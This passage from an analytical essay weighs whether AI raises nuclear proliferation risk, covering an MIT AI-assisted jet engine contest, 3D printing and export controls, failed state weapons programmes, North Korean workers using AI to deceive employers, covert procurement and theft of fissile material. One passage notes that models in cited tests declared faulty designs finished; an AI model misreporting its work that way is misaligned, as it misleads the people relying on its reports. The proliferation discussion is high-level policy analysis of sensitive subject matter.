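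That last detail suggests that AI can do more than repeat what is written down. With good instruments, an agent can learn from practice, somewhat as an engineer does. But a test on a chip takes seconds, and the simulator in this study proved accurate. People have to build and run new heavy machinery before they learn what is wrong with it, and a state doing this for the first time may have no simulation it can trust.

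The closest thing to a test of whether AI helps people build unfamiliar machinery is a contest held at MIT in spring 2026. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes how 31 undergraduates in seven teams had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, with practically unlimited use of frontier models. Many had little relevant training. They used AI to summarise textbooks, compare designs, learn software and look for suppliers, and one team set up an agent as its project manager.

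Two teams got as far as testing a complete engine. One had no members who had worked on gas turbines before, and it relied heavily on AI to choose its design. It was the only one of the three finalists whose small test combustor lit at the first attempt. Suppliers then delayed the team week after week, and its engine test ended early when the rotor rubbed against the housing and seized. The other team, which won, had more experience and resisted using AI throughout. Its engine started and produced thrust.

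Zoltán Spakovszky, who directs MIT's gas turbine laboratory, concluded that AI can substantially speed up this kind of engineering, but that manufacturing, rather than design or analysis, still limited progress. Students also found that AI did little to help them persuade manufacturers to meet a tight deadline, and that the suppliers who delivered were ones they already knew. The teams' results correlated strongly with their years of study.

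The contest was small and had no comparison teams working without AI, so it cannot show how much time AI saved. The students also had MIT's workshops and safety staff, which an isolated government might struggle to match. But a government has years rather than weeks and can hire professionals, and AI models have improved since the spring. The contest does show that a team can move quickly through design with AI and then spend most of its time waiting for parts.

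It also gives some reason to doubt that weaker states would gain most. They have the most room to improve, but the contest suggests that people need a fair amount of expertise before they can tell good AI advice from bad, so a state with very few engineers would have trouble using it. A state with a mature nuclear industry would hardly need the advice. The states with the most to gain may therefore be those with competent engineers in other industries but no experience of enrichment.

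### Would 3D printing get around export controls?

3D printing could make it easier to turn a design into a finished part. Export controls largely depend on officials stopping equipment before it crosses a border. A state that could print the same part at home would need a digital file, which is much harder to intercept, and a printer that ordinary industries also use. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI combined with 3D printing might let states make parts for producing fissile material and so undermine the controls. AI would help design the parts and perhaps, as Bajema and Zarka suggest, help run the printers.

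This worry predates the current generation of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) reported fears that 3D printing would let states move toward a bomb more quickly, easily and secretly, and cited a study that warned of "game-changing technological surprise". Governments that believed this might feel pressure to act at the first sign of a suspected programme. But the same article described 3D printing as only the latest technology to raise such concerns. It cited the Cold War strategist Bernard Brodie, who warned that impressive changes in the tools of war can have little effect on strategy or politics.

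In 2025, Montgomery accepted that the printers were not yet subject to export controls but doubted that this left a large gap. Governments already control some of the powders the printers would need. A state that can't make its own powders has to order them, and an unusual order can alert intelligence agencies, as orders for finished parts have done before. A file can also expose a programme, because anyone who finds it has evidence of what the state intends.

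Printing also takes skill. Montgomery cites a 2017 assessment for the German parliament, which found that printing was slow, that large parts were difficult to print, and that people still did much of the work before and after printing by hand. Engineers also knew less about the properties of printed parts than of conventionally machined ones. These problems may ease as printers improve, and AI could speed up the improvement by helping engineers predict how a printed part will behave. Montgomery adds that there was no evidence that printing had increased the risk of proliferation, but this is based on a study that is also from 2017.

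Montgomery's remaining point concerns the finished plant, so progress in printing does not affect it. Printed centrifuges give off as much heat as conventional ones, and heat probably helped outsiders discover North Korea's secret enrichment site at Kangson. Printing might hide how a state obtained its equipment, but it would not hide the plant in operation. Even so, Kemp considers secret centrifuge programmes enormously difficult to detect, regardless of how their builders made the parts.

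Kemp's work also casts more basic doubt on the importance of printing. If nearly all states can already build a basic centrifuge without goods that export controls could block, a new way around those controls would help them little. Printing would matter more to a state that wanted an advanced machine or lacked conventional workshops, but such a state might well struggle with industrial printing too. Montgomery still favours licensing the export of specialised printers that can make large, complex parts, but warns that new controls might lead other governments to think the equipment is worth having.

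### Does this change the ranking?

AI would have to help more with enrichment than with making a pathogen to change the ranking of nuclear and biological risks, and the 2026 evidence gives little reason to think it does. AI is improving quickly at design, but a would-be nuclear state also has to manufacture equipment, build a plant and keep it running. A biological weapon takes physical work on a much smaller scale.

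Easier engineering also matters little to states that abstain by choice. Montgomery cites the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who observed a growing gap between the number of states able to build nuclear weapons and the number that have them. Allison and Herzog answer that some governments may have held back because the task looked too complicated, and that AI could persuade them it is feasible. This is plausible but hard to test, because a government that never began a programme leaves little evidence of why.

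There is a stronger case that the risk is neglected. Benchmarks now measure AI's ability to design mechanisms and operate engineering software, but there is much less evidence on how much it speeds up the whole process of turning a design into a reliable machine. Researchers could study this with harmless industrial equipment by giving AI to some teams but not others and recording where each team loses time. If the teams with AI finished only slightly sooner, that would support the usual ranking. If they finished in half the time, researchers would need to re-examine the assumption that manufacturing will hold back a weak programme, especially for states with competent engineers and a government that wants a bomb.

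## Could AI help badly run state weapons programmes succeed?

Many states that tried to build nuclear weapons have failed or taken decades, despite having money and foreign help. If they failed mainly because they lacked expertise and managed their projects badly, an AI model that gives expert advice at any hour could be most useful to the kind of government that used to fail. The historical record partly supports this argument, but many failures had political causes that advice would not have removed, and some rulers might have used a better adviser to make things worse.

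### Why later programmes did worse

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), listed 17 states that had decided to build a nuclear explosive, leaving out those that only explored the idea. All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten begun from 1970 onwards, three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, taking about 17 years on average. Six others had apparently failed, and Iran's was unresolved.

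The second average is weak evidence because it rests on only three countries (South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29). The drop in the success rate is harder to dismiss. If chance alone had decided which ten of the 16 finished projects succeeded, the probability that all seven early projects would be among them is only about 1%. Hymans warns that every list of past programmes is unreliable, but notes that other lists show the same trend.

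The trend is puzzling because the technology was getting easier. Most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb, whereas the first few started when the field was new. Weak resolve does not explain the trend well either. French prime ministers wavered for years after the 1954 decision, yet France tested a weapon just over five years after it.

Hymans thinks the main cause was bad management. On this view, a nuclear project runs well when political leaders give scientists ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Rulers of states with weak institutions tend to interfere instead. Mao's China was prone to this, but General Nie Rongzhen, an organisational "genius" according to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of the book, protected the scientists from much of it.

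Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed former officials and scientists about the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, argues that their rulers had nearly the opposite problem and supervised the programmes too little (*Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons*, Good Authority, 2016). Iraqi managers hid major failures and delays from Saddam Hussein, who realised he was not hearing the full story but had no institution that could audit them. In Libya, some staff stayed away because of the commute or took second jobs because the pay was low, and laboratories stood empty when the programme was supposed to be expanding.

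Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had both weakened the state to protect their own power, Saddam by fragmenting its institutions and Gaddafi by dismantling them. Neither made the bomb his top priority, which Braut-Hegghammer considers the main reason they failed, according to a Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) summary of one of her talks.

The two accounts conflict over Iraq. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a debate with Hymans about his book, the reviewer Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam largely left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. Their chief restricted what colleagues could tell one another and insisted on his own technical approach over a proven one. Iraq was also short of trained staff and had weak industry. Hymans replied that political control became suffocating only after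 Saddam's son-in-law took over in 1987, but that cannot explain the six unproductive years before.

Some of the governments least suited to running a nuclear weapons programme are also more likely to start one. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that personalist dictators, who dominate the state themselves instead of sharing power with a party or an army, are especially drawn to nuclear weapons. They reason that a strong army might overthrow such a ruler, whereas a nuclear programme gives military power to scientists. In one dataset used in a 2012 draft of the article, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of the years studied, compared with 2.7% for other governments. In the other dataset, the figures were 7% and 2.1%.

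Part of that gap could reflect slow programmes, since a regime that tries and fails for 30 years adds 30 years to the count. Way and Weeks therefore ran a separate analysis of when programmes began. In one model, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as others to start a programme in any given year. The estimate is rough because the data contain at most 17 starts.

Nuclear weapons programmes can succeed under personal rule. Way and Weeks count both Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China as personalist, and by Hymans's dates the Soviet programme succeeded in four years and the Chinese one in nine. Stalin's government had a highly developed bureaucracy, which Gaddafi's lacked. AI might therefore most help regimes with a determined ruler and a weak state.

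### The case for an AI adviser

Past foreign help usually came as training, visiting experts, blueprints or parts. An AI model could advise every team in a programme every day, even on basic questions. Yugoslavia is perhaps the clearest case in which this might have mattered. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a bomb after India's nuclear test in 1974, but much of the country's scientific talent had left for Western Europe through links created by civilian nuclear cooperation. An AI model would have still been available to advise the scientists who stayed. In Iraq, a second opinion from a model might have exposed a poor technical choice years earlier, and Saddam could have used the model to question progress reports that nobody around him could judge.

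If such help had rescued only three of the six failed projects, it would have doubled the number of successes since 1970. But several of the six ended for reasons unrelated to expertise. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. According to Montgomery, Brazil had no clear motive to go further. Libya's programme was failing by 2003, but Gaddafi gave it up that year as part of a wider effort to repair relations with the United States and Britain.

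Iraq is harder to judge, because its programme stopped after the 1991 Gulf War and specialists disagree about how far it had got. Braut-Hegghammer believes it was dangerously close to a major breakthrough, in which case saving even a year or two might have been enough for it to succeed. Kampani agrees with Hymans on this point and thinks Saddam never came close to a bomb.

Past foreign assistance offers a rough guide to which programmes AI would help. Hymans argues that well-run projects gain a great deal from outside help, while badly run ones gain far less and may even suffer. If AI worked the same way, it would widen the gap between competent and incompetent programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann, who reviewed Hymans's work, doubted that Yugoslavia's experience was typical and pointed to India, which clearly benefited. Hymans answered that India had unusually strong institutions for a developing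 country at the time.

Montgomery's earlier work gives Hymans's argument some statistical support, but foreign cooperation is an imperfect comparison for AI. Cooperation harmed Yugoslavia's programme by giving its scientists a way to leave. AI does not create that problem, so a badly run programme might gain more from AI than from earlier kinds of help.

### Four ways for a technology to stall

Montgomery makes the fullest case for doubting that access to a technology leads to a weapon. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages and argues that the process can fail at each. The first is diffusion, in which new users gain access. Other countries can limit diffusion through export controls, sabotage or better monitoring.

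Adoption means using the technology productively. This takes tacit knowledge, a suitable industrial base and what Montgomery calls absorption capacity, which includes money, organisational maturity and the ability to focus and experiment. Integration means changing the rest of the programme to fit the new technology. A programme built around one method of producing nuclear material may struggle to switch to another, especially if its governance is poor or its leaders are only half committed.

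In the last stage, stabilisation, other countries respond with measures such as arms control and stronger norms, which may contain or reverse the original gain. Montgomery expects governments to keep responding this way to new technologies, because they strengthened export controls after discovering Iraq's secret programme and again after exposing the A. Q. Khan network.

That network is his main case because diffusion seems like it should have worked there. Governments have transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times since the 1950s, but Khan ran something closer to a business, supplying centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Pakistan had lost years to the flawed design that Khan stole, and his customers had many of the same difficulties. Their plans were incomplete, some of their parts were used or broken, and nobody passed on the knowledge needed to make sense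 of them. Khan himself said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained people and technical know-how.

Khan's three customers fared differently. Libya made little progress, and may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poorly designed but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. North Korea chose a better model and moved quickly to make the parts at home, probably succeeding by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Montgomery concludes that Khan did little to bring that test forward.

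Buying from Khan also made a state's weapons programme easier to detect and sabotage. His customers' centrifuges used the same parts, so what intelligence agencies learned about one programme helped them recognise others. By 2000 the American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya. They had infiltrated the network so thoroughly that in 2003 they could follow a consignment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, before it was intercepted. The network's discovery also exposed parts of its customers' plans and Pakistan's. Knowledge of the centrifuges later helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment programme, including with the Stuxnet computer virus.

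Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed proliferation overall. This is convincing for Libya, but less so for North Korea and Iran. He accepts that Khan's help probably enlarged North Korea's stockpile. Israel and the United States still thought Iran's programme dangerous enough to bomb in 2025, despite years of delay.

### Can AI pass on tacit knowledge?

Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's cases involve specialised hardware, whereas general-purpose AI is already widespread and can automate the transfer of tacit knowledge. In their worst case, AI systems could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. Of Montgomery's stages, diffusion has largely happened for AI, and adoption may be easier than before. Their reply applies much less to integration, because a government that can use a chatbot may still be unable to organise a large project around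 its advice.

Unlike Khan's package, a capable AI model could explain the likely reasons for a design choice and answer questions when the first attempt failed. A government running the model on its own computers could also get this advice without a shipment that foreign agencies could track, though it would still need equipment.

How much this helps depends on what kind of tacit knowledge is missing. Some of it is unwritten only because nobody bothered to record it. For example, a designer may not have noted why they chose one material over another, and a good model might work that out from general engineering knowledge. A model can also describe a delicate manual task, but a technician still has to practise it. A team also learns habits that no single member could write down, such as whose measurements to trust and when to stop and test again.

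Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can record some of what experts know and suggest ways to trace a fault. But they think it cannot replace dexterity, intuition or the ability to improvise, and that teams may need new tacit skills to work with it. Many of the experts they interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. Bajema and Zarka also expect institutional problems, because AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same teams.

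That last obstacle has probably shrunk since 2025. It matters most when a programme has to build or adapt its own model, but the agent that programmed a communications chip in 2026 needed no task-specific training. The need for manual skill has changed much less, though Bajema and Zarka expect it to weaken if AI becomes closely combined with robotics.

Neither side has tested its claim directly. Allison and Herzog argue largely by analogy, while Bajema and Zarka rely on expert judgement. The MIT jet engine contest offers some evidence from outside the weapons field. AI seems to have helped an inexperienced team make substantial progress, but experience still mattered. AI may therefore have narrowed the gap between novices and experts without closing it.

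The contest is better evidence about whether AI can make up for missing expertise than about whether it can make up for bad management. The students had chosen to take part and could admit that a component had failed without fearing for their jobs or lives. Allison and Herzog caution that even the best models still need human review in complex, high-stakes work, and that high test scores do not amount to human competence.

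### Which causes of failure could AI relieve?

Of the causes of failure, AI could most plausibly relieve a lack of expertise. As with enrichment, it would probably help most where a programme already has competent engineers. It would help less in a country like Gaddafi's Libya, which also lacked reliable staff and working institutions. A model might do some of a missing engineer's calculations, but the programme would still need people to do the laboratory work.

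AI could also find errors that a team has missed, if the team's records are honest. In Iraq, the people hiding the delays would also have supplied the records. A model might detect contradictions between reports, but it could not inspect a workshop that managers kept hidden. It could even add to the false reports of progress by declaring a faulty design finished, as models often did in Gao and colleagues' tests. A ruler who cannot judge the scientists' work will also have trouble judging the model's output.

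Kampani argues that political leaders lack the knowledge to appraise their experts, and that secrecy makes this worse by removing a weapons programme from the usual outside review. If so, reliable advice from an AI would help a ruler judge his scientists' work. But if Hymans is right about interference, the same advice could harm the programme by giving a meddling ruler technical grounds for repeatedly overruling the scientists. Saddam might have benefited from such advice before 1987, while his son-in-law might have used it to tighten control still further.

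AI would do little to reduce rivalry. Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes competed in ways that damaged both, and hardly anyone supervised Khan. A model could identify duplicated work, but only the government could stop it, and a ruler who fears powerful subordinates may prefer to keep them competing. AI would also do little about the fear of reporting bad news, because scientists who expect punishment for failures will still hide them, even if a model detects them early.

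Weak industry would also remain an obstacle, for the reasons that apply to enrichment more generally. Motive could change more easily, because a ruler who will not make a bomb a top priority at its present cost might do so if it became cheaper and quicker to build. But Bajema and Zarka concluded in 2025 that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear programme. Cheaper advice would hardly have stopped Saddam from invading Kuwait in 1990, at a sensitive moment for the Iraqi programme.

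The government best placed to benefit would therefore have a determined ruler, staff who come to work and some working industry, but too few specialists. That describes Pakistan and perhaps North Korea better than Libya, and Pakistan and North Korea both built a bomb without AI. AI might have done more to shorten their programmes than to rescue the ones that failed. This would still be dangerous because other governments would have less time to respond, eight years less if a project that once took 18 years took ten.

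### Iraq's other weapons

Iraq also gives some reason to question the usual ranking. Kampani noted that the regime failed to build a nuclear bomb but succeeded with chemical weapons, biological weapons and ballistic missiles. He meant this as an objection to Hymans, since bad government had not ruined those other programmes. But it also suggests that shortages of expertise and competent management held back the nuclear programme more than the others. An AI adviser that eased those shortages might therefore help such a state more with its nuclear programme than with its chemical one, which had already succeeded.

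This is a stronger challenge to the ranking than the argument about enrichment, because it gives a reason why AI might help more with nuclear weapons than with the alternatives. But the nuclear project also demanded more from Iraqi industry, whose weaknesses AI would not have fixed, and a state that already has biological weapons might use AI to make worse ones. The usual ranking also rests largely on what individuals and small groups could do, and they have no government bureaucracy for AI to help run. At most, the nuclear risk may deserve a higher place for a few determined governments with weak institutions.

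Analysts could also overestimate how much AI helps badly run programmes. Hymans argues that exaggerated estimates of what weak states can achieve encourage disastrous preventive wars, citing the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A government that assumed AI had made every such programme fast and competent might attack one that was making no progress. Intelligence agencies would need to know whether a programme's scientists have the staff, workshops and freedom to act on good advice before treating AI as a reason for alarm.

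## Could AI help states obtain controlled equipment in secret?

A weapons programme with good technical advice still needs equipment, and a country with weak industry has to buy some of it abroad. Export controls make this risky, because every purchase gives a supplier, a licensing officer or an intelligence agency a chance to notice the programme. AI could weaken the controls by making convincing deception easier. North Korea has already used AI to deceive employers on a large scale, but the documented fraud concerns jobs and money, so the argument that AI could help states obtain nuclear equipment in secret still rests mostly on analogy.

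### How a purchase becomes a warning

Few countries make every machine, material and instrument that a nuclear programme uses. Montgomery argues that some states also buy abroad because they doubt their own industry and want a bomb quickly. Pakistan, Libya and Iran were all slow to start making parts at home. They depended on foreign suppliers, though partly by choice if Kemp is right about how easy a basic centrifuge is to build.

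To get an export licence, a company has to tell its government who will use the item and why. Officials can refuse or ask for more information. Governments also ask companies to watch for orders that don't fit the buyer's stated business. Intelligence agencies can compare what companies report with what they know about shipments, payments and other orders. An enquiry that looks harmless to one supplier may alarm an agency that has heard about five similar ones.

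Even a successful purchase can reveal a secret programme. North Korea's order of aluminium tubes was key intelligence about its enrichment programme, and Montgomery thinks governments could have used it to constrain the programme if they had handled it better. North Korea later gave the United States samples of the tubes, which carried traces of highly enriched uranium. A suspicious order is a reason to investigate, but it can mislead a government that already believes a weapons programme exists. Before the 2003 invasion, US officials presented Iraq's order of aluminium tubes as evidence of a centrifuge programme, but the tubes were for rocket motors.

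Agencies do not always stop a purchase they discover. They let the Khan network run, for example, until it seemed too dangerous to leave alone. Montgomery adds that early warning made it possible to negotiate with Libya and Iran while their programmes were still small or had produced nothing. If AI helped a state buy equipment unnoticed, other governments would lose information and time to negotiate, as well as the chance to block a shipment.

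### Why AI might make deception cheaper

Allison and Herzog count covert procurement and deception as part of the hiding strategy. Both take skilled people, who must write to foreign companies in those companies' languages, answer technical questions and keep a false story consistent for months. A programme with few such people can deal with only a few suppliers at once, and the suppliers can notice their mistakes. A language model can do much of this work cheaply, so controls that rely on people noticing oddities should become weaker.

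Even Montgomery accepts that deepfakes and disinformation could provide cover for a weapons programme. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, drew on interviews with 32 experts and concluded that new technology is undermining confidence that secret programmes can be found. They also expect deception to become cheaper and more widespread, and cite the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks it will become easier to plant false data in an adversary's systems than to detect it. But Geist's subject is deterrence between nuclear powers, and the interviewees' concerns about proliferation centred on enrichment. Applying these views to purchasing is reasonable, but it extends what Geist and the interviewees said.

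Approaching more suppliers would not by itself help a secret programme much, because it would raise the chance of detection along with the chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that each approach has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of alerting the authorities. Ten approaches would give a 40% chance of at least one success and a 40% chance of at least one alert, and fifty would raise both to 92%. If AI also made the deception convincing enough to cut the chance of an alert to 1% per approach, fifty approaches would still carry a risk of about 40%. To help much, AI would therefore have to make each approach more convincing, and even then the risk would keep growing for a programme that needs many different items over several years.

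### North Korea's remote workers

The closest evidence comes from North Korea, whose IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, in violation of UN sanctions. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) reports that these workers have used AI since 2024 to make their operations larger and more sophisticated.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep jobs at technology companies. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job. They seemed unable to write basic code or a professional message without help, yet they passed technical interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. Earlier operatives had trained for years at North Korean universities, which limited how many the regime could deploy, and Anthropic concludes that AI has effectively removed that limit. Anthropic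 could observe only operatives who used Claude, so its sample probably overstates how much the workforce as a whole depends on AI.

The security company CrowdStrike found that more than 320 companies had hired such workers in the 12 months before August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That was up 220%, which implies about 100 companies the year before. CrowdStrike attributed most of the workers' success to automation, though some of the increase could reflect better detection.

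Income does not seem to have risen as sharply. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the eleven governments of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), estimates that the workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than in 2023. This range is uncertain, because the report's figures also suggest that about 1,450 to 3,200 workers earned an average of $10,000 a month, which comes to $384 million a year at most. The MSMT calls its headcounts conservative, which may explain the gap.

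North Korea makes more from stealing cryptocurrency. The US State Department puts the thefts at more than $2 billion in 2025 (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). The MSMT reports that North Korean hackers also use chatbots to write more convincing phishing messages and to develop malware. In November 2026, Google described a suspected North Korean group that attacked cryptocurrency organisations by combining AI-enabled deception with the misuse of AI coding assistants (Reddy, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, 2026).

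### From revenue to nuclear equipment

These reports show that a sanctioned state has used AI to deceive people and raise money, but they do not show it using AI to buy nuclear equipment.

Anthropic cites an FBI assessment that the remote-worker schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians over schemes that it said fund those programmes (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*).

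It is much harder to establish how much of the money reaches the nuclear programme. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) points out that the organisations receiving the money also spend it on infrastructure and consumer goods, and criticises the MSMT for not mapping how the payments connect. SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026) summarises research by the security firm DTEX, which traced $1.97 million over three months through Korea Ryonbong General Corporation, a sanctioned defence entity. At that rate the company would handle about $8 million a year, or 1% to 2% of the workers' estimated income in 2024. DTEX also found that the scheme helps fund domestic programmes and military supplies for Russia.

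Two organisations are more closely linked to nuclear procurement. North Korea's Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry, which manages the nuclear weapons programme day to day, runs its own IT teams through a front company in China. Another front company, under the department that oversees missile and nuclear development, sends IT workers to China and also buys goods there for sanctioned weapons programmes. The MSMT names drone components among those goods. The same company may have some people who deceive employers and others who deceive suppliers, and they could easily share tools. But the only uses of AI that the MSMT describes are phishing, malware and false identities.

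North Korea also already has nuclear weapons, so extra revenue can enlarge its arsenal but cannot increase the number of nuclear states. The case is better evidence of what AI could do for a state that already has front companies, smugglers and years of practice than of what it could do for a government starting from nothing.

There are good reasons to think this kind of fraud would also work for buying equipment. Sales managers, like recruiters, judge strangers from documents and conversation, and they have a commercial reason to believe the customer. Companies kept hiring North Koreans despite years of government warnings. If recruiters can miss the deception, a small manufacturer with no security staff might too.

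But buying equipment is riskier than applying for a remote job, because a failed purchase may lead an intelligence agency to the rest of the programme, while a rejected applicant can apply to another company. Equipment also has to be shipped from a factory, across borders, to a site, whereas remote workers can deliver their work over the internet.

Even North Korea's remote IT workers need human accomplices. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged 14 people with helping them get jobs at American companies, and the crackdown also led to two arrests and the seizure of 187 devices (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*). A secret purchase of heavy equipment would probably need at least as many accomplices, and AI does little to stop them from talking or getting caught.

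### Using AI to find illicit trade

Governments and companies can also use AI to detect smuggling. Allison and Herzog report that intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit procurement in trade flows, financial records and shipping data. Agencies have good reason to keep their success rates secret, since the figures would help smugglers judge their chances of being caught.

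Montgomery cites one published trial from 2021, by Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States, in which machine learning applied to news articles failed to spot known proliferation risks. News articles are a poor substitute for customs records, and AI has improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence of what agencies can do now. Montgomery's broader concern that officials may not trust a system that cannot explain its results is still relevant. Illicit nuclear purchases are also so rare in ordinary trade that most orders a system flagged would probably be innocent, and people would still have to investigate them.

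AI companies have had some success against North Korean users. Anthropic banned the accounts in the remote-worker scheme. When a separate North Korean hacking group opened four accounts, automated checks banned two of them before anyone entered a prompt, and the group abandoned the others. But users can turn to other companies' models. The MSMT reports that another group, which already had ChatGPT accounts, acquired accounts for the Chinese model DeepSeek in 2025.

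If buyers and investigators have equally good models, the outcome depends largely on their other advantages. A buyer has to convince only one supplier of each item and can use a commercial model as soon as it comes out. Investigators may be able to see enquiries made to many suppliers in several countries. Comparing those enquiries may reveal contradictions in a story that convinced each supplier separately, so a state that uses AI to contact more companies also gives investigators more to compare.

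That advantage exists only if companies and governments share their records. Allison and Herzog warn that promising detection tools may go unused for years because of sovereignty concerns, commercial secrecy, slow validation and bureaucracy. Shaw and colleagues suggest that AI defences may be the only way to counter AI deception, which makes these delays more worrying. For now, AI probably helps a buyer more when dealing with a single supplier, but agencies have more to gain from it when investigating a whole network, if they can combine the data.

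Finding illicit activity does not guarantee that anyone will stop it. The FBI blamed North Korea within five days for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, but by September 2025 the thieves had converted all of it into ordinary currency. In 2024 one of the MSMT's member governments told China about the front company that earns money for the atomic energy ministry. China has not indicated that it acted, and better AI would not have changed its response. Heavy equipment moves more slowly than cryptocurrency and is easier to seize, but a government still has to be willing to seize it.

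### What the analogy can support

The argument holds only if AI makes deception easier, the deception works on suppliers of controlled goods, and the resulting purchases bring a state closer to a bomb. The North Korean cases are good evidence that AI makes deception easier, and they make it plausible that the deception would work on suppliers. They offer almost no evidence that the purchases would bring a state closer to a bomb, which also depends on whether the state can use what it buys.

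Governments may respond by tightening controls, as Montgomery expects, but Allison and Herzog observe that the big improvements in detection came after crises. Controls may therefore recover in the long run, but one or two states may get what they need before anyone realises the old warning signs no longer work.

If AI makes it easier to deceive suppliers, that could matter more for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because a nuclear programme needs specialised industrial equipment, while much biological work uses ordinary laboratory supplies. This is some reason to rank nuclear risk higher than usual relative to biological risk. The contrast with chemical weapons is weaker, because governments also control many of their ingredients. Easier deception would also matter little to a state that could make the equipment at home. Without evidence that AI has helped a state get equipment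 it could not otherwise have bought, the argument justifies studying suppliers' defences but only weakly supports ranking nuclear risk higher.

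## Could AI help someone steal weapons-usable material?

Advice on enrichment, better management and secret purchasing would all help a government make fissile material, but someone who stole enough of it would not have to make any. The usual ranking relies on production being hard, so theft bears directly on it. AI seems likely to help mainly with research before an attempt and much less with reaching the material. The hacking abilities that AI models gained in 2026 make that conclusion less certain but do not overturn it.

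### What a group could do with stolen material

Wier and Bunn (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, started from the physics of fission, the materials and weapon design, and concluded that a well-organised and sophisticated terrorist group could potentially build a nuclear device. They warned against exaggerating the danger and thought this might be among the hardest missions such a group could attempt. But they saw few grounds for confidence that a highly capable group would fail if it obtained enough material.

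That conclusion depends on the "if". In testimony to Canadian members of parliament, available on openparliament.ca, Bunn said that making the material is well beyond any plausible terrorist group. He added that over 90% of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went into producing material rather than designing and building the bomb. A pioneering industrial project is a poor guide to what a small group would have to spend, but the figure gives an idea of how much effort stealing the material could save.

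Not everyone accepts that the rest of the task is within reach. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay also from 2006, argued that two studies of the time had "greatly exaggerated" the threat of terrorists building a crude weapon, though it said the threat was neither insignificant nor safe to ignore. The essay was not responding to Wier and Bunn, but it concerned the same route to a bomb.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both think the task is very hard and the danger serious, and they differ mainly over how likely a group is to complete a series of difficult steps. A crude device is physically possible, but that doesn't establish that a particular organisation would recruit the right people, keep them working together and stay hidden while several governments searched for the missing material. Hymans's history of state programmes gives the sceptics some support, because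 governments with money and laboratories failed through bad management. But those governments had to produce their own material, and a group that had stolen it would not.

AI advice on construction matters more if the sceptics are right, because a group that could probably build a device alone has little to gain from it. Even then, its effect is limited. Suppose, with invented figures, that a capable group has a one in a thousand chance of obtaining material and a one in three chance of then building a device that works. Perfect advice on construction could at most triple the overall danger. Help with obtaining the material could in principle raise it far more, so theft deserves closer attention than construction advice.

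### Layers of protection

Independent layers of physical and digital security protect nuclear material, so that no single failure should give an intruder access. The Frontier Model Forum calls this principle "defence in depth". The first aim is to prevent an attempt, partly by keeping sensitive information from anyone who might plan one. If someone tries anyway, the barriers should reveal the attempt and slow it down long enough for an armed response.

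Layers are powerful because the chances of getting past each one multiply. If an intruder has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent barriers, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1%. A modest advantage at every barrier can help an intruder more than a large advantage at one. If AI raised the chance at one barrier to 50%, the overall chance would rise to 0.5%, but if it doubled the chance at each barrier to 20%, the overall chance would rise to 0.8%.

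The example also assumes that the barriers are independent. If the same knowledge helped an intruder with several of them, the true chance would be higher than the multiplied figure. Case Lackner and Kara therefore urge operators to analyse physical protection, computer security and safety systems together, and to keep revising the analysis as AI models improve instead of working through a fixed checklist.

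The Frontier Model Forum points out that security strategies work partly because outsiders know little about how operators secure particular materials and sites. AI might weaken that secrecy before it weakens protections such as guards and walls, which do not depend on it.

### What the 2025 workshops found

The Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation jointly held two virtual workshops for AI developers and nuclear security experts, in July and October 2025, along with individual and group consultations. The two communities had had little contact before. The Forum paid for the series, though Case Lackner and Kara present their account of it as independent research.

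The organisers asked only how general-purpose AI models could help someone steal the category of material most directly usable in an improvised weapon, or sabotage a site badly enough to harm people beyond its boundary. Sabotage is a serious danger, but it does not give anyone a nuclear weapon. The organisers left out flaws in the AI systems that nuclear operators use.

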